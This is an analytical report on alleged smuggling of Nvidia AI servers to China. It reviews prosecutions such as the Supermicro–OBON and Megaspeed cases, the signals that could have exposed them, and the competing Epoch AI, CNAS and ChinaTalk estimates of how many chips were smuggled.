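The indictment does not name the buyer. The Star's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026), a Bloomberg report, identifies it as the Bangkok company OBON and lists Alibaba among the final customers. Both names come from anonymous sources. US authorities had not publicly accused either company when the report appeared, and Alibaba denies dealing with OBON or taking part in smuggling. All three defendants have pleaded not guilty.

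The first known warning came from Supermicro's own sales figures. OBON bought nearly $100 million of servers in the quarter that ended in June 2024, and the rapid increase led Supermicro to audit OBON and pause shipments that October. Shipments later resumed, and Supermicro's compliance staff paused them again in April 2025 but soon lifted the hold. The alleged $510 million of diversions began around the same time. The staff ordered another review in August, and several days after the visit for that review, BIS asked Supermicro to stop all shipments to OBON.

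Seventeen months passed between the first audit and the charges. Someone noticed the problem early, but the sales continued because the buyer kept passing the checks.

Nonproarchive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) summarizes the indictment's account. Chang allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases, which made it look as though the buyer had enough data-center space. The group also allegedly filled warehouses with dummy servers, non-working copies of the real machines. Before a Commerce Department inspection in December 2025, surveillance cameras filmed Sun and another broker allegedly using a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and moving them onto the dummies.

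An inspector who only counted boxes and read serial numbers could have missed the dummies, but switching on a few machines at random would have exposed them. The claim that the servers were in storage was also odd, since idle servers lose value.

Two outside signals were available before the charges, one of them in import records. Bloomberg found that OBON's imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around the October 2024 pause, recovered in 2025 and climbed sharply in April and May. The spring surge was weak evidence of smuggling, because the United States was then about to require permits for chip sales to Thailand, under the scheme it later abandoned, and a lawful Thai buyer would have had the same reason to hurry.

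The other signal was OBON's lack of electric power. According to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON did not have the 100 megawatts of data-center space that its servers needed. Epoch AI's estimate of $26 billion of servers and networks per gigawatt supports that figure, since $2.5 billion of hardware would need about 96 MW. The servers allegedly diverted in the spring of 2025 would have needed 20 MW by themselves. OBON had announced one small data center in Bangkok, and all the AI data centers operating in Thailand totaled only a few hundred megawatts.

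Nvidia disputes that this was suspicious. A spokesperson said that a startup's growth plan in a friendly country is an opportunity and "not a 'red flag' to be feared", and that startups can use servers as security to raise money for data-center space. This explanation is reasonable for a first order, because companies often buy hardware before their building is ready, but weak for purchases that continued into a second year without a site to match. Nvidia also did not sell directly to OBON, which bought from Supermicro.

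The false leases suggest that somebody at Supermicro was asking about capacity, or at least that the defendants expected to be asked. If somebody was asking, the capacity check was already in use, and forged documents were enough to pass it.

### Megaspeed

The Commerce Department opened its inquiry into Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud provider, in 2024. The Commerce and Justice Departments say in a joint statement that "proactive monitoring" had revealed suspicious activity. In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to the company. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation.

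This chronology needs some caution because "proactive monitoring" could mean anything from a search of customs data to a tip from a competitor.

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said that the chips Megaspeed bought from Nvidia never entered Singapore, The Korea Times reported. The inspection of the company's premises there could therefore produce interviews and documents but not a count of the chips. Singapore is investigating whether Megaspeed made false declarations and whether servers sent to Malaysia went on to another country. Its authorities did not find enough evidence to charge Alice Huang, but they barred her from returning.

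Megaspeed's purchases were visible in trade records, which show $4.6 billion of Nvidia imports. Reuters has since reported $13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware under US export controls, according to The Business Times' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*. That hardware would need about 510 MW of IT power, using the same conversion as for OBON.

The $8.7 billion difference does not measure smuggling, because the trade records may be incomplete and some of the contracts may have been for servers that were never delivered. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Delivery records would show which explanation is right, and prosecutors can demand them from Nvidia.

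The imports themselves could also have a lawful explanation. NextShark's *U.S. blacklists Megaspeed, the Nvidia chip buyer in the Huang scandal* cites a report by The Next Web that Megaspeed rented much of its hardware to Alibaba. If the servers stayed in Malaysia and Alibaba used them over a network, that was a legal workaround until the remote-access rule of November 2026. Large imports would be expected from a cloud company whether it was renting out its chips or smuggling some of them.

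On 23 November BIS put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist, the Entity List, along with six other companies, including a Singapore unit of Alibaba. Eastland and Diaz, in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe*, quote the official reason as a "significant risk of these entities being or becoming involved" in diversion. That wording covers future conduct, so the listing does not establish that Megaspeed smuggled anything. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba denies ever diverting restricted chips.

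The listing also came late, 17 months after Nvidia had stopped selling to the company. Megaspeed already needed a licence for advanced chips under a rule that took effect four days before the listing. According to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*, the practical change is that BIS will now presume it should refuse a licence.

By early December 2026 prosecutors had not charged Megaspeed. RedState's *Nvidia, Employees Subpoenaed in DOJ Probes Into Illegal AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites a CNN report that the Justice Department expected to charge people tied to the company soon. It was unclear whether Alice Huang would be one of them. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help in chip smuggling* notes that such investigations can end without charges.

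### Smaller rings and failed orders

Operation Gatekeeper, which investigators in Texas made public in 2025, is better established because Hao Global, a Houston company, and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. The authorities also seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash and took two other businessmen into custody, according to the Department of Justice's *US Authorities Shut Down Major China Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Hao Global had told Lenovo that the user of its H100s was in the United States. A sale between two American addresses needs no export licence and creates no customs record, so an outsider could see nothing until the goods left the country, by which time they allegedly carried false labels.

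In October 2026, the Department of Justice announced three charges against Greg Lui, who owns a computer company in California, in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). An FBI official alleged that Lui had sold servers to the Chinese government. According to NDTV Profit, he allegedly worked with others in 2023 and 2024, shipped the servers through Malaysia and Singapore, and gave American manufacturers false papers about the destination. The charges came two to three years after the alleged shipments.

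One of Lui's orders was for 27 H100 servers at a total of about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. If the whole $300 million was spent on similar servers, it bought about 1,070 of them, containing about 8,500 chips in total. If a single customer ran them all in one building, they would draw roughly 12 MW, which is just enough for a satellite search to have a good chance of finding the building.

In November 2025 prosecutors charged another group over a smaller trade. The Department of Justice alleges that 400 A100s reached China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that the conspirators received $3.89 million from China by bank transfer. Law enforcement stopped two further exports, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. Agents must have learned of the group before those shipments could leave, but it is unclear how. The 400 A100s would draw only about 0.4 MW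 of power, far too little to detect from overhead imagery.

Some alleged smugglers never got any chips. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people who had allegedly tried to buy servers for China through companies in Thailand. The first deal, in October 2023, failed after a company involved in the sale could not verify the user, according to the Department of Justice. A second attempt in April 2024, for 500 servers, also failed. Investigators later obtained text messages in which the three discussed how to make the purchases look genuine and what the chips were worth in China. Black-market prices were therefore evidence of motive, but they did not lead anyone to the defendants.

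The Taiwanese case moved faster. Prosecutors allege that Feihu resold its 74 B300 servers between January and April 2026, and they charged eight people before the end of the year. The newspaper UDN reported that one of them was a Supermicro manager who allegedly took hush money but had no part in the sales. If that is true, an insider who could have reported the trade knew about it while it was going on.

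### The cases against the signals

| Case | Alleged conduct | Charges and pleas | First known warning | Outside signal beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro and OBON | 2024 to 2025 | charges March 2026, not-guilty pleas | jump in the seller's sales | import surge, too little power |
| Megaspeed | still under investigation | none by early December 2026 | unspecified monitoring by Commerce | $4.6 billion of imports |
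| Operation Gatekeeper | false American user, false labels | two guilty pleas, two others charged in 2025 | unclear | none known |
| Greg Lui | 2023 to 2024 | charges October 2026 | unclear | none known |
| A100 exports | October 2024 to January 2025 | charges November 2025 | unclear, but before the third shipment | none known |
| Orders through Thailand | October 2023 and April 2024 | charges March 2026 | failed check on the buyer | none, as no servers moved |
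| Feihu, Taiwan | January to April 2026 | eight people charged in 2026 | unclear | none known |

None of these cases is known to have begun with a price, an online listing, a power reading or a model release. None is known to have begun with an informant or a seized message either, although messages later became important evidence. The clearest starting point is the jump in OBON's purchases, which Supermicro saw in its own accounts. Shipping records showed the same pattern, but Bloomberg published its analysis of them after the charges. Malaysia's seizure of 30 misdeclared servers in October 2026 is the clearest example of an inspection that found contraband.

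Sales figures have two advantages over the public signals. They include the customer's name, and they go to someone who can stop the next shipment. Street prices don't identify anyone, and listings mostly identify small dealers in China whom American prosecutors cannot reach. A model's fingerprint points to its developer, but not to a seller or a shipment.

To convict someone of smuggling, prosecutors also have to show that the person knew what was happening. No outside signal, such as a 100 MW shortfall in power use, can prove that, but a chat about where in China to send the servers can. This is one reason court documents are full of messages and false papers. It also makes them a poor guide to how an investigation began, since an agent might have started with a customs database or a forum post and had no need to mention it in the charges.

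### Cases that nobody caught

The known cases are the ones that somebody noticed, that investigators could prove, and that involved people within reach of the police, so they are not a random sample of smuggling. Liaw and Sun were in California when agents arrested them, while Chang was still a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. A chain that runs from a Malaysian buyer through a Hong Kong trader to a customer in Shenzhen may include nobody whom American authorities can arrest.

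This distorts any attempt to measure how well a signal works. In an invented example, 100 groups are smuggling chips, and 40 of them cause a visible jump in a country's imports. If the authorities catch half of those 40 but only one in twenty of the other 60, 20 of the 23 known cases will show an import jump. An analyst who studied those cases would conclude that the signal appears in 87% of smuggling operations, when the true figure is 40%.

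The same problem makes it unsafe to dismiss signals that started no known case. Investigators who never search listings will not open cases that begin with listings. There are also too few cases to rule these signals out, because the first warning is clear in at most three, counting the Malaysian seizure. Even if those three were a random sample and none had begun with a price, listing, power reading or model release, such signals could still start up to 63% of all cases, at the 95% confidence level.

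Court records also contain almost no information about false alarms. To calculate a likelihood ratio, an analyst would need to know how many lawful cloud companies had sudden growth in imports or ordered servers before they had the power to run them. Prosecutors do not charge those companies, and if BIS inspects one and finds every chip in place, the public seldom hears of it. BIS could improve the evidence considerably by publishing anonymized results for all its inspections, including the reason for each visit.

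The known cases are also biased toward older smuggling, because in most of them charges came between ten months and three years after the alleged conduct. Most of the trade in B300s during the autumn of 2026 is therefore unlikely to reach court before 2027, and some of it may not until 2029. For now, most of the cases show only how the signals perform on the smuggling of 2023 to 2025, when the premium was lower and supplies were easier to find. None of them involves an unlocked chip, and the charges so far are for moving hardware rather than for forbidden remote use.

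### Nvidia's changing position

In May 2025 Jensen Huang told reporters in Taipei that there was no evidence of any AI chip diversion. The New York prosecutors allege that smugglers were sending $510 million worth of servers to China at about that time. Commerce also asked Nvidia for its records on Megaspeed that month.

Neither fact shows that Huang knew of a particular case. OBON was Supermicro's customer, and Commerce's request may have come after he spoke. But he was wrong about the evidence. As Epoch AI notes, the New York Times, the Wall Street Journal and The Information had all reported widespread smuggling in 2024.

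Nvidia has since changed its argument and now cites prosecutions as proof that its checks work. After the March 2026 charges over the failed orders through Thailand, it said that the would-be smugglers "failed to clear our diligence process", according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. That case supports Nvidia's argument, but the Supermicro charges, announced less than two weeks earlier, describe a buyer that passed one check after another.

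Those dummy servers also show that a clean inspection may be only weak evidence that a buyer still has its chips. Suppose inspectors catch 30% of the buyers who have diverted their chips and never accuse an innocent one. If the probability of diversion was 50% before the inspection, a clean result lowers it only to about 41%.

On 1 December 2026 Huang told members of Congress that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. This is a much narrower claim than the one he made in Taipei, because it depends on what Nvidia believed, and so on how hard it looked for diversion. After hearing him, Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "wilful blindness". The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas but treats the company as a witness and not a suspect.

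Even if few servers actually sell for $3 million, the asking prices in Shenzhen cast doubt on Nvidia's further claim that Huawei's progress means Chinese buyers have no need to smuggle Nvidia hardware. Nvidia's own actions also suggest that smuggling remains a problem. Besides the tracking tool it announced on 30 November, it promised to hire three new compliance and security officers, who will report directly to Huang.

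## Estimates of how many chips were smuggled

Prosecutors and journalists have described cases involving roughly 160,000 chips, and nobody knows how many cases they missed. Three groups of researchers have tried to estimate the total by combining the reported cases with assumptions about unreported smuggling.

The available totals are too rough for estimating smuggling by subtracting China's lawful chips from all the chips it has. Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) records that mishandling Oracle's chips had inflated the institute's count of the world's AI computing capacity by about 1 million H100e. The error was 5% of the world total but larger than the institute's central estimate of all smuggling into China.

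### Epoch AI's model

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (29 April 2026) estimates how much smuggled computing capacity reached China by the end of 2025. It separately estimates how many chips were diverted to China from lawful supply chains and how many were resold inside China. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be both diverted and resold, so the two totals should roughly agree.

Most of the inputs are uncertain, so the model uses a Monte Carlo simulation. It picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times. The median is the middle result, and the 90% range leaves out the lowest and highest 5%.

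The diversion side starts with twelve alleged cases from 2024 and 2025, which total about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The H100e figure is higher because many of the chips were B200s, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Supermicro's sales to OBON (141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (111,000 H100e) make up almost 90% of the H100e total.

Both of those figures may include chips that never reached China. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. The list includes the other 50,000, which could be in China, in a warehouse or at a site that Nvidia did not visit. The model therefore uses a range of 0 to 50,000 for the number that reached China. For Supermicro, it uses a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion of servers, because the indictment alleges that most of what OBON bought went to China.

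The model then takes off about another 20% for false or exaggerated reports and divides by the detection rate, which is the share of all smuggling that has come to light:

*total smuggled = alleged total × share that is true and reached China ÷ detection rate*

The middle of each range gives a rough estimate. Half of Megaspeed's missing chips, three-quarters of Supermicro's sales and all the smaller cases add up to about 191,000 H100e. Subtracting 20% leaves 153,000, and dividing that by a detection rate of 25% gives about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

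The resale side uses a different calculation:

*total smuggled = number of sellers × chips per seller ÷ share of the trade that goes through sellers*

The model's assumptions for 2024 are 38 to 150 dealers in China, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. The geometric midpoints, used because the ranges are so wide, are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or roughly 120,000 chips in all. Some buyers arrange smuggling without a dealer, and journalists rarely hear about them. Epoch AI guesses that dealers handle 82% of the trade, which raises the total to about 145,000.

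That simple product is probably too low, because a few very large dealers pull the average well above the median. Under the assumed distribution, the average dealer sells about 2,700 chips a year, and the total would be nearly 250,000. The simulation gives each dealer its own volume and also allows the whole market to be larger or smaller than expected.

For 2025 the model uses a wider range for the number of sellers, 20 to 200, because fewer reporters counted them that year. It also allows for much larger dealers between April and July, when the United States had stopped sales of the H20 and Gate of the Era was selling hundreds of B200 systems. The resale-based estimate has a median of about 700,000 H100e through 2025, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

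Epoch AI combines the two sides by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to diversion because indictments contain specific quantities. The combined median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of China's total AI computing capacity and 3% of the world's.

The result is closer to 700,000 than to 530,000, even though the lower figure has more weight, because both distributions have a long tail of very high values. Suppose two estimates are each equally likely to be 200,000, 500,000 or 1.25 million. Each has a median of 500,000, but if one draws a value at random from each and averages the two, the median of those averages is 725,000. Averaging the two sides on a multiplicative scale would have given about 610,000 or less.

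Averaging also makes the result look more certain. The top of the combined range is 5.5 times the bottom, compared with 9 times for diversion and 10 times for resale. The narrower range is reasonable only if the errors in the two estimates are unrelated, but the estimates share some evidence. Five reported cases appear on both lists, and the $1 billion trade that the Financial Times described in 2025 may include some of the same servers as the Supermicro indictment. The real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

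### How much smuggling comes to light?

The estimate of diverted chips depends more on the detection rate than on any other assumption. The table shows the totals it would imply for both the 282,000 H100e alleged, taken at face value, and the rough figure of 153,000 after discounts.

| Detection rate | Total from 282,000 H100e | Total from 153,000 H100e |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 353,000 | 191,000 |
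| 60% | 470,000 | 255,000 |
| 33% | 855,000 | 464,000 |
| 25% | 1.13 million | 612,000 |
| 10% | 2.82 million | 1.53 million |

Epoch AI is inconsistent about the upper limit. The main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a note gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The simulation probably uses 60%, because 24.5% is the geometric mean of 10% and 60%, while the geometric mean of 10% and 80% is 28%. The difference affects the low end of the estimate but barely changes the high end.

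The median is based on an analogy with other crimes. Epoch AI cites detection rates of 25% for tax evasion and 33% for corporate fraud, and considers these better comparisons than drug smuggling. It argues that finding a shipment afterwards is easier than intercepting it. Drug smuggling leaves fewer invoices, but when investigators catch a company that has smuggled chips for two years, its invoices can reveal the earlier shipments, as a fraudulent company's accounts can reveal earlier fraud.

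The analogy is weaker in other respects. A tax authority can audit a random sample from its list of taxpayers to learn how much its ordinary audits miss, but no one has a list of chip smugglers, and no government has published the results of random inspections of chip buyers. Tax inspectors and company auditors can also demand records in their own countries, whereas BIS has little power to investigate in China. These differences suggest a rate below 25%. The size of the largest orders suggests a higher rate, since it is hard to buy $2.5 billion of servers without anyone noticing.

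The share of schemes detected can also differ from the share of chips detected. If one scheme smuggles 100,000 chips and 99 others smuggle 100 each, investigators who find the large scheme and nine small ones have found 10% of the schemes but 92% of the chips. The model uses the share of chips, so a detection rate from another crime is useful only if it is a share of money or goods, or if large and small offenders are equally likely to be caught.

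The detection rate also depends on when the list of cases was compiled. Charges often come a year or more after the smuggling, so a list compiled in April 2026 should cover a smaller share of the smuggling in 2025 than of that in 2024. The charges against Greg Lui, for example, came six months later and could add about 8,500 H100e to the list, or 3%. Epoch AI counts such pending cases as undetected, so a later version of the model should use a longer list and a higher detection rate.

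### Two earlier estimates

Grunewald and Fist estimated for CNAS that about 140,000 chips reached China illegally in 2024, with a 90% range of roughly 20,000 to 800,000. In October 2023, they had estimated a 50% chance that the number for 2024 would exceed 12,500. They raised their estimate elevenfold because of reports of much larger deals.

In one of the two smuggling routes in Epoch AI's model, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips and pass them to dealers in China. The model includes 38 to 150 sellers on this route. That range is based on the roughly 70 distributors that the Wall Street Journal found, on the assumption that the true number could be half or double that.

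The number of chips per dealer is far less certain. Taken together, the news reports suggested an average of only about 200 chips per dealer per year, which would mean 15,000 chips for 75 dealers. But some reported orders were for thousands of chips, so Grunewald and Fist treated 200 as the bottom of the range and put the top at 12,000, which would mean 900,000 chips. Their median therefore depends mostly on their judgment of how typical the large orders were.

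On the other route, a real cloud company in Southeast Asia orders chips directly from server makers and sends some of them to China. The model assumes 1 to 10 such companies, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips a year and diverting 40% to 99% of them. The midpoints give about 60,000 diverted chips. Grunewald and Fist thought there was only a 20% chance that smugglers had also used this route on a large scale in 2024. The biggest allegations since then, against OBON and Megaspeed, look much more like this route, although much of the alleged diversion happened in 2025.

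They also warned that their method probably makes smuggling look easier than it is, because they had concentrated on how it could succeed.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* extends the estimate to the end of 2025 and gives a total of 452,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 194,000 to 1.3 million. It takes 140,000 for 2024 from the CNAS report and uses a simulation for 2025, which gives a median of 312,000. The same simulation gave 240,000 before the Supermicro indictment, which raised the figure by 30%.

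| Estimate | 2024, H100e | 2025, H100e | Total through 2025, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 103,000 | not covered | not covered |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

Epoch AI converted the CNAS figure in the table from chips to H100e. About a third of the chips in the CNAS model are older A100s, which do less than a third of an H100's arithmetic. ChinaTalk counted every chip as one H100e, and correcting this would lower its total to about 415,000.

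The three estimates agree within a factor of two, but this is weak confirmation because they share much of the same evidence. The CNAS model used the Wall Street Journal's count of distributors, and ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both took that count from CNAS. They also both used the Supermicro indictment and the Financial Times' $1 billion figure. If the typical dealer sold far fewer chips than reporters were told, all three estimates would be too high.

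ChinaTalk adds up lawful imports, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely abroad, and gets a total of 2.8 million H100e. Another independent check comes from a companion article, which started from the computing needed to train and run Chinese models and reached nearly the same number. This supports the total but not the estimate of smuggled chips. ChinaTalk puts remote use at about 1.03 million H100e, and the total would be the same if smuggling were twice ChinaTalk's estimate and remote use were 452,000 H100e lower.

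### Could overlapping lists reveal the unseen cases?

Analysts could apply capture-recapture to smuggling cases, the overlap method that could also estimate the number of sellers from two newspaper searches. This would replace the borrowed detection rate with a measured one. If journalists had found a quarter of the cases that prosecutors knew about, and were equally likely to find other cases, they had presumably found a quarter of all cases.

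The lists in Epoch AI's report show how easily the method can fail. The diversion list has twelve cases. The resale list has six entries with quantities, if one counts Gate of the Era as part of the Financial Times' total, and five of these are also on the diversion list. Multiplying the two counts and dividing by the overlap gives 12 × 6 ÷ 5, or about 14 schemes, which would mean that investigators had found nearly all of them. But each of the five shared cases was discovered only once, and is on both lists because the news reports about it covered both ends of the trade.

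Separate lists from prosecutors and journalists would be better, but they would still break the method's assumptions in several ways:

- **Independence.** Reporters follow up indictments, and agents read newspapers. This increases the overlap and makes the total look too small. But prosecutors look for people they can arrest, while reporters in Shenzhen talk to dealers who are out of reach, which reduces the overlap and makes the total look too large.
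- **Equal chances.** Both groups are more likely to notice a very large scheme. They may therefore find the same few giants and wrongly conclude that little else exists. A scheme that neither group could ever find does not enter the calculation at all.
- **Correct matching.** Journalists often hide names. The broker known as "William", who arranged an order for 2,400 H100s, could appear in a court case under his real name without anyone making the connection. Each missed match makes the estimated total larger.

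The method also counts schemes, which range from 6 to 80,000 chips on the present list, so even a correct count would give little information about the number of chips.

This method would work better with serial numbers. Suppose investigators recorded the serial numbers of 400 smuggled chips in China, perhaps at repair shops, and Nvidia traced 100 of them to buyers on the list of known cases. The estimated detection rate would be 25%, with a margin of error of about 4 percentage points if the 400 were a random sample. In practice the margin would be wider, because chips from one shipment tend to stay together. Investigators would also have to exclude chips that entered China lawfully.

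Internet scans might provide another sample. Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* reports that Lava, an Israeli security company, identified 32 B300s through Nvidia's monitoring software, which outsiders can sometimes reach without a password. Lava could not tell where the chips physically were. Such scans would find only chips whose operators left the software exposed, but they do not depend on reporters or prosecutors.

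### New figures since April 2026

Trade statistics provide the most useful additional evidence. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, compared Chinese and Malaysian trade records for 2024 and 2025, much as Fisman and Wei did for Hong Kong. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling could explain the gap. China does not forbid the trade, so smugglers have much less reason to mislead Chinese customs than Malaysian customs.

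At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would represent about 180,000 H100e, or about 90,000 if the Chinese figures reflect black-market prices twice as high. Either number would be a substantial share of Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000, even though the gap covers only one route, and neither requires an assumption about detection. But some of the servers may not contain restricted chips. Customs offices also normally record imports by country of origin, so Malaysian-made servers sold through Singapore could appear in China's figures but not in Malaysia's exports to China. The trade gap makes very low estimates of smuggling less plausible but cannot confirm Epoch AI's estimate.

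SemiAnalysis has published a much higher figure. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs* reports that SemiAnalysis believes more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, not counting the H20 and H800, and claims that the Commerce Department has reached a similar conclusion. SemiAnalysis did not give the number or types of chips.

Tom's Hardware converted SemiAnalysis's 1.5 GW figure into 1.5 million B200s or 2.1 million H200s by assuming that it covers only the chips' own rated power. That would equal 2.1 to 3.8 million H100e, well above Epoch AI's range. If the 1.5 GW also covers servers and network equipment, it would supply only about 1 million H100s, which is within the range. The figure may also include chips that arrived in 2026. Without knowing what it includes, we cannot tell whether SemiAnalysis's estimate conflicts with Epoch AI's.

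Another high figure is harder to trace. Fernholz, in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China’s most powerful AI models*, credits Epoch AI with an estimate that about two million advanced chips entered China in 2024 and 2025 by routes designed to hide their destination. Epoch AI's April report puts the number at 466,000, with an upper limit of about 1.1 million, and its overview *Geopolitics of AI* still gave the April estimate in mid-November. The two million figure may include chips sold legally, since ChinaTalk counts about 1.5 million H20s sold to China before the April 2025 ban. It should not be treated as a revision of the April estimate until its source is found.

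Nvidia argues that the problem is tiny, but the figure it gives is compatible with large-scale smuggling. In response to Lava's findings, it told Tom's Hardware that diversion was "less than one half of one percent in recent court cases". Nvidia did not explain what this is a percentage of. If it means the world's AI computing capacity of about 20 million H100e, half of one percent is 100,000 H100e. Court cases include only the smuggling that prosecutors found and charged. If they cover a quarter of all smuggling, the total would be 400,000 H100e, which is within Epoch AI's range.

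### What the totals leave out

All three smuggling estimates cover only chips that physically entered China, not chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over a network. Most of this remote use was a legal workaround until November 2026. ChinaTalk estimates it separately at 600,000 to 1.8 million H100e, with even less evidence than for smuggling, because cloud companies do not disclose their customers. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, concludes that smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing capacity. That is close to ChinaTalk's 52%, but it combines smuggling with remote use that was mostly legal. No one has published an estimate of forbidden remote use alone.

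These models also leave out computing power gained by unlocking chips. If a lock held 100,000 H100s to half speed, removing it would add 50,000 H100e without any shipment or sale for the models to count.

The totals also exclude smuggling to other countries. Grunewald and Fist cite a Bloomberg report that nearly 9,000 AI chips, worth $300 million, reached Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company in six months. Epoch AI's case list leaves out converted gaming cards, and its estimate stops at the end of 2025, before most of the trade in B300s.

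The estimates count smuggled chips that arrived in China, so the 660,000 includes chips that have failed or sit unused and provide no computing power. ChinaTalk does not adjust for chips that have burned out, and it doubts how well large clusters of smuggled chips run without Nvidia's support.
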